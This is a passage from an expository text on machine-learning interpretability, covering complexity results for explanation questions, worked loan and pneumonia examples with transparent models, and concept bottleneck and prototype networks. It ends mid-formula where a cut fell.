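Computer scientists have tried to define interpretability without referring to an audience. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its models' decisions. The paper uses three main questions.

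Suppose the bank refuses an applicant if 3*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* is at least 4. Here *a* is 1 if the applicant has defaulted in the past five years, *b* is 1 if repayments are above 40% of income, and *c* is 1 if the credit history is shorter than two years. Each is otherwise 0. An applicant with a recent default, high repayments and a long credit history scores 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, so the bank refuses her.

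- Minimum change: how few of her answers would have to be different to reverse the decision? One is enough. Without the default her total would be 2, and with lower repayments it would be 3.
- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of her answers that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other answers are? It is *a* and *b* together, which give 5 points even if *c* is 0. The default alone gives only 3.
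- Counting completions: if some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a refusal? With *a* = 1, the four combinations of *b* and *c* give totals of 3, 5, 5 and 7, so the bank refuses three of the four.

These questions correspond to ones an applicant might ask: what would have got her the loan, what decided the outcome, and how likely a refusal was once the bank knew about the default. But the formal versions leave out a good deal. Both single changes count equally in the minimum-change question, although she may be able to reduce her repayments but can't undo a default. The figure of three in four is a probability of refusal only if all combinations of *b* and *c* are equally common.

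### What makes a question hard

With three items, anyone can answer all three questions by hand. Complexity theory is about how fast the work grows as the model gets larger, and it sorts problems into classes:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.
- NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", even if finding that evidence takes very long. The hardest of them are NP-complete. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.
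- #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. The hardest, called #P-complete, are probably harder than the NP-complete ones.

The results also involve coNP, the class of yes/no problems where a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, and Σ₂ᵖ, a class above NP where even checking a proposed solution can be hard.

Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of models with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. The decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches can rejoin. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the bank's rule. A multilayer network has extra layers of nodes between input and output.

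| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, the computer finds the smallest sufficient reason by sorting the applicant's answers by how strongly each one pushes towards refusal, then taking them in order, strongest first, until the refusal is certain. In the example, it takes *a*, but 3 points are not enough, so it adds *b* and stops. The same ordering gives the minimum change.

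Counting generally has no such shortcut. With 50 open items there are more than 10^15 combinations, and their totals can all be different. But if the weights are small whole numbers, the computer can quickly tally how many combinations reach each possible total. All three questions are therefore easy for a points score like the bank's, although counting is hard for perceptrons in general.

In a decision tree, the path an applicant follows is a sufficient reason for the decision, but it may include unnecessary conditions. A computer can quickly remove these one at a time until all the remaining ones are needed. The result depends on the order of removal and may not be the smallest sufficient reason. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete even for a single tree.

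If the complexity classes differ, as most experts believe, the table supports the common opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. The exception is counting, where the basic classification puts perceptrons and neural networks in the same class. The table doesn't rank trees against linear models, because each does better on one question. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, for minimum change, shallow networks with six layers are more interpretable in their sense than deep ones with 36. This result depends on a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

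### Ensembles and additive models

The bank's ensemble of 500 trees does badly by this standard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that all four questions in the table are harder for tree ensembles than for single trees. Finding a minimum change, for instance, goes from P to NP-complete. The questions remain intractable even if no tree exceeds a fixed small size.

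Reducing the number of trees helps. For every question except the smallest sufficient reason, the known methods take roughly *m*^*k* steps, where *k* is the number of trees and *m* is the number of end points in each. Three trees with 64 end points each take about 262,000 steps, which a computer can do quickly. With 500 such trees, the number of steps has more than 900 digits. Reducing the number of models does not help in the same way for ensembles of linear models, because finding a minimum change or checking a proposed reason is already intractable with two models.

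Additive models are common examples of transparent models. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that how hard they are to explain depends heavily on the inputs and on what produces each feature's curve. If each feature has only a few fixed values, such as 0 to 5 late payments, a computer can quickly find minimum changes and smallest sufficient reasons, however complicated the curves are. It tries every value of each feature and records how far the curve can raise or lower the total.

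If the inputs can range freely, the difficulty depends on the curves. Smooth curves made from simple polynomials remain easy. But Bassan and colleagues prove that for curves from neural networks or boosted trees, which are trees trained in sequence to correct earlier errors, minimum change is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient reason is also intractable. Counting completions is #P-complete for every kind of additive model they studied. Answering these questions can therefore be computationally intractable even for a model that analysts routinely call a glass box.

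Developers of additive models often divide a feature such as income into a limited number of bands. This avoids much of the difficulty, because minimum changes and sufficient reasons become easy to compute again. Rounding the weights makes counting manageable too, provided that the features have few values.

Interactions between features bring the difficulty back. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models whose components are neural networks. If each component depends on a single feature, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason with a number of checks that grows in proportion to the number of features, though each check may be hard. If components can combine even a small fixed number of features, the problem is as hard as for unrestricted neural networks. It becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse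 and overlap little.

Refaeli and colleagues also suggest a stricter kind of reason that is easier to find. Suppose debt appears in two components, one with income and one with payment history. A strict reason has to guarantee the decision even if debt is high in one component and low in the other, a combination no real applicant could have. Such a reason is always valid, but it may be longer than necessary. In tests on nine benchmarks, the reasons were still much shorter than those from standard methods.

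### The ranking depends on the question

All these results concern single decisions, and the ranking of model types by difficulty can reverse when the question is about the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that settles every decision a model could make. This problem is in P for decision trees, although finding the smallest set that settles one decision is NP-complete. For linear models, the single-decision problem is in P and the whole-model problem is coNP-complete.

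A linear model can be hard to understand as a whole. Suppose a bank uses a points table in which two items carry 4 points each and a third carries 1, and it refuses anyone with at least 4 points. The third item never changes a decision, because it could only matter if the other two added up to exactly 3, which they never do. A reader will notice this with three items, but for a long list of finely graded weights, finding out whether some combination hits an exact total is a classic hard problem.

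In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied reasons that hold with high probability instead of always. Finding such a reason with no superfluous feature is NP-hard for a single decision, even when the model is a decision tree, but the corresponding problem for a whole model, averaged over a fixed dataset, is in P even for neural networks. Judged by the second problem alone, a neural network would count as computationally interpretable. Anyone who uses complexity to rank models therefore has to decide which questions matter, and has to do so on grounds other than the theorems.

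### Does computing time measure human understanding?

If no fast method can find the smallest reason for a refusal in every case, then no explanation tool or loan officer can promise to find it quickly. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove a stronger result for models with yes-or-no inputs in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee even an approximately best change that would reverse a decision by a tree ensemble, a nearest-neighbour model or a network with one hidden layer. A bank using such a model might be unable to keep a promise to tell every refused applicant the smallest change that would get her the loan.

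But these are statements about the worst case as models grow, and a bank has one particular model. Two five-item points scores used together belong to a class that is intractable in general, yet an officer could work out any applicant's result from the two tables in a minute. Most practical methods for finding changes don't guarantee the best one, but Artelt and colleagues note that the results are often useful anyway. They recommend studying average cases and settling for reasonable explanations where the best one isn't essential.

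An answer that is easy for a computer to find can still be useless to a person. A linear model with 10,000 features is in the easiest class for minimum sufficient reasons because the computer only has to sort the features, but the reason it finds could contain 4,000 of them. The same model would probably fail Merry and colleagues' test, because nobody could give a useful account of how its features combine. Their test is more convincing here, since the applicant has to read the answer rather than compute it.

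Computational interpretability and human understanding can also favor different designs. Bassan and colleagues conclude from their results on ensembles that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. But deep trees, like the one with 30 levels, are hard for a person to understand as a whole. Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability from the more common emphasis on human understanding.

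Experiments suggest that some kinds of complexity are harder for readers than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked participants to work out a system's response, verify a suggested response, and judge whether a change in the input would alter that response's correctness. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did, and this pattern was consistent across tasks and subject areas. Neither a complexity class nor a parameter count reflects whether a reader already knows the concepts.

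Barceló and colleagues present their definition as a formal notion that mostly agrees with popular opinion about which models are interpretable, but they don't claim that it is the right one. It is most useful for deciding which guarantees a lender can realistically offer about its explanations. Only experiments with people can establish whether an applicant or an officer understands those explanations.

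## How is a decision read from a transparent model, and when does the reading mislead?

Reading a decision from a transparent model means working out which parts of the model applied to a case and what each contributed. Anyone who has the model can do this exactly. The result can still mislead, because an accurate description of the model may be wrong about borrowers or patients.

### Rule lists

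A rule list is a series of conditions, and the first one that a case meets decides the prediction. The CORELS list for the Florida defendants predicts an arrest if a person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences meets the second condition, so the list predicts an arrest. A 19-year-old woman with the same record meets none of the conditions, so it predicts no arrest. There is no obvious reason why the younger woman should be less likely to be arrested, and a defence lawyer could point to the exact condition responsible for the difference.

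CORELS searches for the rule list that best balances few errors against few rules. Checking every possible list would take far too long, even for a fairly small dataset. As Rudin explains, CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge numbers of lists without checking them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Each rule after the first in a rule list applies only to people who met none of the earlier conditions, so it can mislead when read alone. Someone who quotes only the last of 40 rules may think its pattern holds for everyone, when it holds only for the small group that the first 39 rules didn't cover. Stating the earlier exclusions along with the rule prevents this, but that is practical only if the list is short.

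### One loan, worked in full

The weights in a logistic regression, unlike those in a points score, needn't be whole numbers. The general formula is

log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a feature and each *b* after the first is its weight. The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Training picks the weights that make the known outcomes of past loans as probable as possible. Suppose that it gives a bank this formula:

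log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income − 0.1 × years in job

An applicant has missed two payments, owes 40% of her income and has been in her job for five years.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.0 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 × 2 | +1.6 |
| Debt | 0.03 × 40 | +1.2 |
| Years in job | −0.1 × 5 | −0.5 |
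| Total | | −0.7 |

The risk is 1/(1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%, so it refuses her. With one missed payment the total would be −1.5 and the risk about 18%, so she would get the loan.

The applicant learns what counted against her and by how much. She can also work out what would have changed the decision. A risk of 25% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.1, so her total has to fall by 0.4. Either debt of 26% of her income or nine years in her job would have been enough. If she actually missed only one payment, she knows that she was refused the loan because of the error.

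The loan officer can check each entry against the file and redo the sum if one is wrong. She can also see what the formula leaves out. It has no entry for savings, so if the applicant has some, she can decide whether they justify an exception.

The developer learns how the bank treats all applicants. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and each year in a job lowers the log-odds by 0.1, no matter how many years came before. An applicant with four missed payments, the same debt and 30 years in one job would have a default risk of only 17% and get the loan. The developer may doubt that so many years in a job make up for four missed payments.

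Even this short formula is easy to misread. Each missed payment has the same weight, 0.8, but raises the risk by a different number of percentage points. For an applicant with this debt and job, the risk is 9% with no missed payments, 18% with one, 33% with two and 52% with three. A small weight can also have a large effect. The weight for debt is only 0.03 because the formula counts debt in single percentage points, yet debt added 1.2 to this applicant's total.

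The main reason for the refusal depends on what the applicant is compared with. If contributions are measured from zero, missed payments contributed most. But if the average applicant has one missed payment and debt of 10%, missed payments add 0.8 more to this applicant's score than to the average applicant's, and debt adds 0.9 more, so debt is the main reason. A bank that gives customers a "main reason" should therefore say what it compared them with.

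### Curves instead of weights

An additive model can replace each weight with a curve, so that the credit for years in a job can level off after, say, eight years. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, has the formula

log-odds = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + selected pair terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each single-feature *f* is a curve, and each pair term is a table with one feature along each side. To train the model, the program divides every numerical feature into bands and starts with flat curves. It fits a small decision tree to the model's current errors using one feature, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through all the features many times. The final curves are averages over several models trained on different samples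 of the data. Caruana (2020) describes a further stage for the pair terms, in which the program freezes the curves, ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and fits as many of the best ones as the user wants.

To read a prediction, a person looks up the applicant's value on each curve, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. The curves are usually centred so each averages zero over the training data. A positive value then means a higher risk than average for that feature, which gives the bank a consistent way to rank its reasons.

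People who can read a model's curve may also disagree about whether it should be used. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, showed seven data scientists an additive model trained on real loans from the company LendingClub. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8%, and then fell. All of them could read the curve, and five thought the rise made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the low end of the curve anyway, and one of them said that a model shouldn't punish people for having no debt. Another kept the rise, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

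### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-based system trained on the same kind of data produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

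The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had made their risk low.

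The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women might also have received intensive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression. Its asthma weight was also negative, but anyone could change it to zero or a positive number.

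Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model had 46 single-feature terms and ten pair terms. It was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the earlier study had not noticed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, explains that the rule-based system of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned both patterns. Reading one transparent model therefore doesn't reveal everything another model has learned from the same data.

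Caruana and colleagues proposed either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Because the terms are centred, removing one doesn't shift the overall level of the predictions. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since related features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

Wang and colleagues later edited the model together with a physician. They set the asthma effect to zero, which they called conservative because asthma may well raise the risk. They also levelled the curve after age 100, where predicted risk had dropped suddenly and there were very few patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the change to the age curve affected 28 people, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. Measured accuracy therefore fell slightly, although physicians considered the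 edited model safer. Nobody tested whether patients would fare better with it.

Caruana (2022) considers the original model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only when doctors use it to decide what care patients get.

### Weight that moves between features

When two features rise and fall together, the data may not determine how much weight each should have. Suppose the bank also records late fees, and it has charged exactly one for every missed payment. The term 0.8 × missed payments could then become 0.4 × missed payments + 0.4 × late fees, or even 1.8 × missed payments − 1.0 × late fees. All these versions give every past applicant the same risk, but the last one seems to show that fees make people more reliable. If the bank began to waive fees, that version would also raise a customer's predicted log-odds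 of default by 1.0 for each fee waived.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found such disagreements between additive models of the Florida data. A model with smooth curves showed a strong effect of race, while another of similar accuracy showed almost none. The second model was a variant of the explainable boosting machine that at each step updated the feature that reduced the error most, so it made little use of features whose information it could get from stronger ones. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't show that the predictions are unrelated to race, because other features can carry the same information.

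Ignoring a feature can also make predictions less accurate for small groups with little effect on the overall results. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the standard explainable boosting machine, its prediction loss, a measure of error, rose by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. The 6% figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants.

Developers can check for the problem by refitting the model with different samples, random seeds and training methods, and distrust any curve that changes a lot. The standard explainable boosting machine reduces the problem by training on one feature at a time in rotation. But this tends to split an effect between correlated features, so each looks weaker than the two together. In that case, it is better to read the sum of their contributions. Opaque models have the same problem. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*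 (2026) reports that a new random seed can reorder correlated features in a post-hoc ranking while accuracy barely changes.

### Signs that flip

A weight describes the effect of a feature while the model's other features stay the same, so adding a feature can reverse its sign. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

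| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 get flu (10%) | 40 of 200 get flu (20%) |
| Younger people | 4 of 200 get flu (2%) | 32 of 800 get flu (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 get flu (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 get flu (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups, but most of the vaccinated people are old, and old people get flu more often. A logistic regression that leaves out age would therefore give vaccination a positive weight, while one that includes age would give it a negative weight, even though both models describe the data correctly.

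Analysts can check the sign of a feature's weight by listing other features that might affect both that feature and the outcome, adding those for which data exist, and seeing whether the sign holds. Experts in the subject have to draw up the list, because the model does not show which relevant features went unrecorded. Whoever reports a weight should also name the other features in the model. For example, it is wrong to report that vaccination raises the risk of flu when the model shows only that vaccinated people had more flu, without allowing for age.

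### Features and values that nobody can interpret

The curves in an additive model are visible, but they do not explain a decision if the features are unnamed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* trained explainable boosting machines on card transactions with anonymised features. The models detected fraud very well, but a reader can see only that some unnamed quantity raises the risk when it falls between two values. A bank can avoid this by using a feature only if someone can state in a sentence what it measures and how to compute it.

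Features with ordinary names can also mislead if some of their values are codes. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model's curve still ran straight across that range.

Chang and colleagues found a subtler case in intensive care data. The curve for a measure of how well the lungs oxygenate the blood showed the risk of death dropping sharply at exactly 332. Doctors often skipped this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A model with smooth curves could not represent the drop and instead underestimated the risk for patients with values between 300 and 600. Its curve looked more plausible but was less faithful to the data.

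Developers can give missing values their own category, and they can print the number of cases beneath each part of a curve. Caruana and colleagues recommend this kind of data display, which would immediately show that the middle section of the heart-rate curve contains no cases.

### Interactions behind a single curve

A curve for one feature shows its average effect across everyone, which may be accurate for very few people. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age among patients without cancer. Among those with cancer, the pair term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest and declines with age, possibly because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. Someone who read a young cancer patient's risk from the age curve alone would underestimate it.

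Pair terms help, but they create an ambiguity of their own, because a model can move an effect between a pair term and the two single curves without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this with simple logical rules. Suppose that a bank's model adds 1 to the log-odds if an applicant has both high debt and a short credit history, and otherwise adds nothing. There are several ways to write this:

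| Term | All in the pair | Split between terms | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| High debt | 0 | +1 | +0.25, or −0.25 if debt is low |
| Short history | 0 | +1 | +0.25, or −0.25 if history is long |
| Pair | +1 if both | −1 if either or both | +0.25 if both or neither, −0.25 if only one |

An applicant with both problems gets a total of 1 from every column, and everyone else gets 0. But someone who read only the high-debt line would conclude from one column that debt doesn't matter and from another that it matters a great deal.

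Lengerich and colleagues propose a remedy called purification, which puts as much of the effect as possible into the single curves. A program computes the average of each row and column in the pair table, moves it to the matching curve, and repeats this until every row and column averages zero. The purified version is unique under mild conditions, but it depends on how common each combination of values is. The figures in the table assume that all four combinations are equally common, and a bank with a different mix of applicants would get different curves from the same model.

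Terms with three or more features are harder to show. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) suggests plotting one or two of the features while fixing the rest at typical values, which shows only a slice of the term. If a model has no interaction terms, the developer can compare its predictions with actual outcomes in separate groups, such as young and old borrowers. She can also add pair terms and see whether predictions for new cases improve.

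### Taking a weight for a cause

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) defines an interpretable pricing model as one that makes cause and effect "within the model" clear to people. Lower debt causes a lower score within the bank's formula, but this does not show that it makes a borrower more likely to repay. Lipton notes that people can improve the debt ratio used in American credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. This improves their scores without changing their ability to repay.

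Past decisions can also shape the data, as they did with asthma. Suppose a bank always required a guarantor for seasonal workers, and few of those loans defaulted. A model trained on the bank's past loans, without a feature for guarantors, might give seasonal work a negative weight, which lowers the predicted risk of default. If the bank took that weight as a reason to stop asking for guarantors, defaults could rise.

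Some past decisions leave traces in the curves. Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. In the intensive-care data, the predicted risk dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors intervene at those thresholds. Wang and colleagues found a small dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104°F in a model of sepsis in children, and suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician on the team flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't make these children look healthier than they were.

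A developer who forces a curve to rise steadily before looking at it would never see such dips, so it is better to inspect the unconstrained curve first. But inspection can't establish a cause. Caruana and colleagues write that a feature's apparent effect may come from overfitting, correlation with other features or the influence of unmeasured ones, and they could not tell which of these caused the jumps in their own age curve. An experiment could often identify the cause, but a hospital can't ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients to find out what happens. It can instead ask the doctors who treated these patients what they did differently.

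## What makes a model only partly transparent?

The usefulness of a partly transparent model depends on which part a person can read, whether the model bases its decision entirely on that part, and whether that part is labeled accurately. A network that shows a loan officer four clearly named scores but computes the decision from something else helps her very little. So does one whose score for "steadiness of income" also encodes other information.

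### Concept bottleneck networks

The bank's network that estimates four concepts from account transactions is a concept bottleneck network. Its formula is

prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *x* is the raw input, in this case two years of transactions. The first part, *g*, is an ordinary neural network that turns the transactions into concept scores. The second part, *f*, turns the scores into a risk and receives nothing else. Suppose that *f* is

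log-odds of default = 0.5 − 2.5 × steadiness of income + 1.0 × reliance on short-term credit + 1.5 × debt burden − 1.0 × saving

An applicant's scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, in that order. The total is 0.35, which means a risk of 59%, and the bank refuses anyone above 25%. If the loan officer changes the first score to 0.8 because the applicant now has a permanent job, the total falls to −1.15 and the risk to 24%, and the applicant gets the loan. The officer can make this change and follow its effect without understanding *g*, which remains unreadable.

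Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained networks on 36,369 knee x-rays to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The concepts were ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. To simulate a radiologist's corrections, they replaced some of the network's concept scores with the recorded values. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. No radiologist took part, and a real one would sometimes make mistakes.

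Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept values and *g* learns separately to estimate them. In sequential training, *g* comes first and *f* then learns from its estimates, so it can adapt to their errors. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

error in the decision + *λ* × error in the concepts

A small *λ* lets the network make its concept scores less accurate if that improves the decision. With joint training and a *λ* of 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the x-ray grades slightly worse. The scores in that network still had clinical names, but *f* had learned to use them for something other than the concepts they named. Independent training gave the lowest error on the x-rays once all ten concepts were corrected, but slightly higher error than the other two methods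 when none were.

Sending a decision through concepts can make a network rely less on irrelevant details. Koh and colleagues also trained networks to identify 200 species of birds, and in one experiment they pasted images of each species onto its own kind of background. When they shuffled the backgrounds for the test, an ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% for a jointly trained bottleneck network. Several species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

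Some networks display concepts without using them to decide. One common design predicts the concepts and the decision separately from the same hidden layer, so editing a concept doesn't change the decision. Another gives *f* both the concepts and the raw input, which arrives through what researchers call a side channel. Editing a concept then has some effect, but the side channel may carry information about the same concept, and the officer cannot correct that part. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* counts a readable part as belonging to the model's own reasoning only if changing it directly changes the output. The survey still accepts designs with side channels as intrinsically interpretable, but notes that their explanations match the computation less closely.

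The effect of correcting a concept, like a weight in a transparent model, need not reflect cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a network's score for swelling could improve its arthritis grade even though swelling does not cause arthritis.

### Concept scores that carry more than their labels

A concept score can contain information beyond what its label describes, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained *g* to estimate two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained *f* to use the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Because both concepts were false for every remaining digit, *f* should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the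 time.

The extra information came from the exact values of the concept scores. A concept score is a probability that reflects how far an image is from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does, so it might get 0.03 where the zero gets 0.001. Both scores mean "not a four", but the difference helps *f* identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues trained *g* before *f* and without reference to odd and even numbers, so leakage does not require joint training.

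In the second experiment, the network had to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but it had concept scores for only two of them. The true answers for those two settle half the cases, since the third quantity matters only if the first two disagree. The best possible AUC from those answers alone is 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 because its scores for the first two quantities also carried information about the third. Each score alone predicted the third quantity with an AUC of about 0.75.

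This means the 0.2 for steadiness of income might also contain information about where the applicant shops, if that helps to predict default. The weight of −2.5 would then not show how much steady income matters. Similarly, Mahinpei and colleagues point out that even if a score for tremors predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors themselves may not. Leakage also undermines corrections. When the officer replaces 0.2 with 0.8, she may unknowingly erase the extra information or give *f* false information about the applicant's shopping.

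A score can also be right for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed that a network can estimate a concept accurately without relying only on features of that concept. In the bird pictures used for training, every picture of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises a species from its head alone could still get the leg colour right. An officer who corrected a score produced this way would be correcting a guess about the species.

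### Attempts to stop the leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues tried three obvious remedies. The first, training the two parts separately, had already failed with the digits. The second gave the network an extra, unnamed score to hold whatever the named concepts missed, but this score did not reliably pick up the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones. The third forced the scores to be uncorrelated, which also failed, partly because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

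Rounding every score to yes or no works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage, while rounded scores gave about 0.5, as expected without leakage. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could reveal a good deal about the data. Twenty such answers have over a million possible combinations, so a network could in principle use them as a code. Rounding also discards legitimate doubt, so an income the network is 51% sure is steady counts the same as one it is 99% sure about.

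Other designs made leakage worse. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a long list of numbers instead of one score, to recover the accuracy a narrow bottleneck loses. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that such models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck networks, because the lists can hold more unlabelled information. It proposes a training penalty on any information in a score beyond what its concept requires.

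Researchers now measure leakage directly. One score compares how much a network's estimate of a concept tells about the final answer with how much the concept's true value tells, and it is zero if the estimate adds nothing. A second score does the same for what one concept's estimate tells about another concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four designs, training each of them once:

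| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Its concept scores show little leakage because the decision doesn't use them. A developer who reported only the leakage score would therefore make the least useful set of concepts look like the best.

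*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs that learn from labelled concepts, including the one with the penalty on surplus information. It measured leakage, how much of the evidence for a concept came from the correct region of the picture, and whether a concept picked out similar-looking regions in different pictures. The networks did poorly on the last two measures, even when their concepts and final answers were highly accurate. Networks with rounded scores leaked less than those with unrounded scores, but were often less accurate and harder to train. Leakage also fell when the developers aimed for more accurate concepts.

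The choice between avoiding leakage and preserving accuracy is hardest when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that confining a network to such a list can make its predictions substantially worse. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to detect missing concepts. If the bank's model predicts default much better with unrounded scores than with rounded ones, its four concepts probably miss something that matters, which the bank's credit experts can try to identify and name.

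### Prototypes and similar cases

A prototype network explains its decisions by comparing images with stored examples. To identify a bird, it converts each region of the photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close this is to the prototypes, which are the embeddings of certain regions of training pictures. It then adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. A person can see that the network chose "cardinal" because the bird's crest resembled a stored one, and the decision is based entirely on such comparisons. But she can't see how the network turns a picture into an embedding, which determines what counts as similar.

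The network can measure similarity differently from how a person would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, added noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, and made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's belly. They also showed that a network that had learned to associate JPEG compression with certain species computed different similarities for compressed and uncompressed pictures that looked alike to a person. People given the explanation "this looks like that" may supply their own reason for the resemblance, such as the shape of the crest, but the network may have used a different one.

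The same approach works for loans. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified a large network for data in tables so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

predicted risk = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

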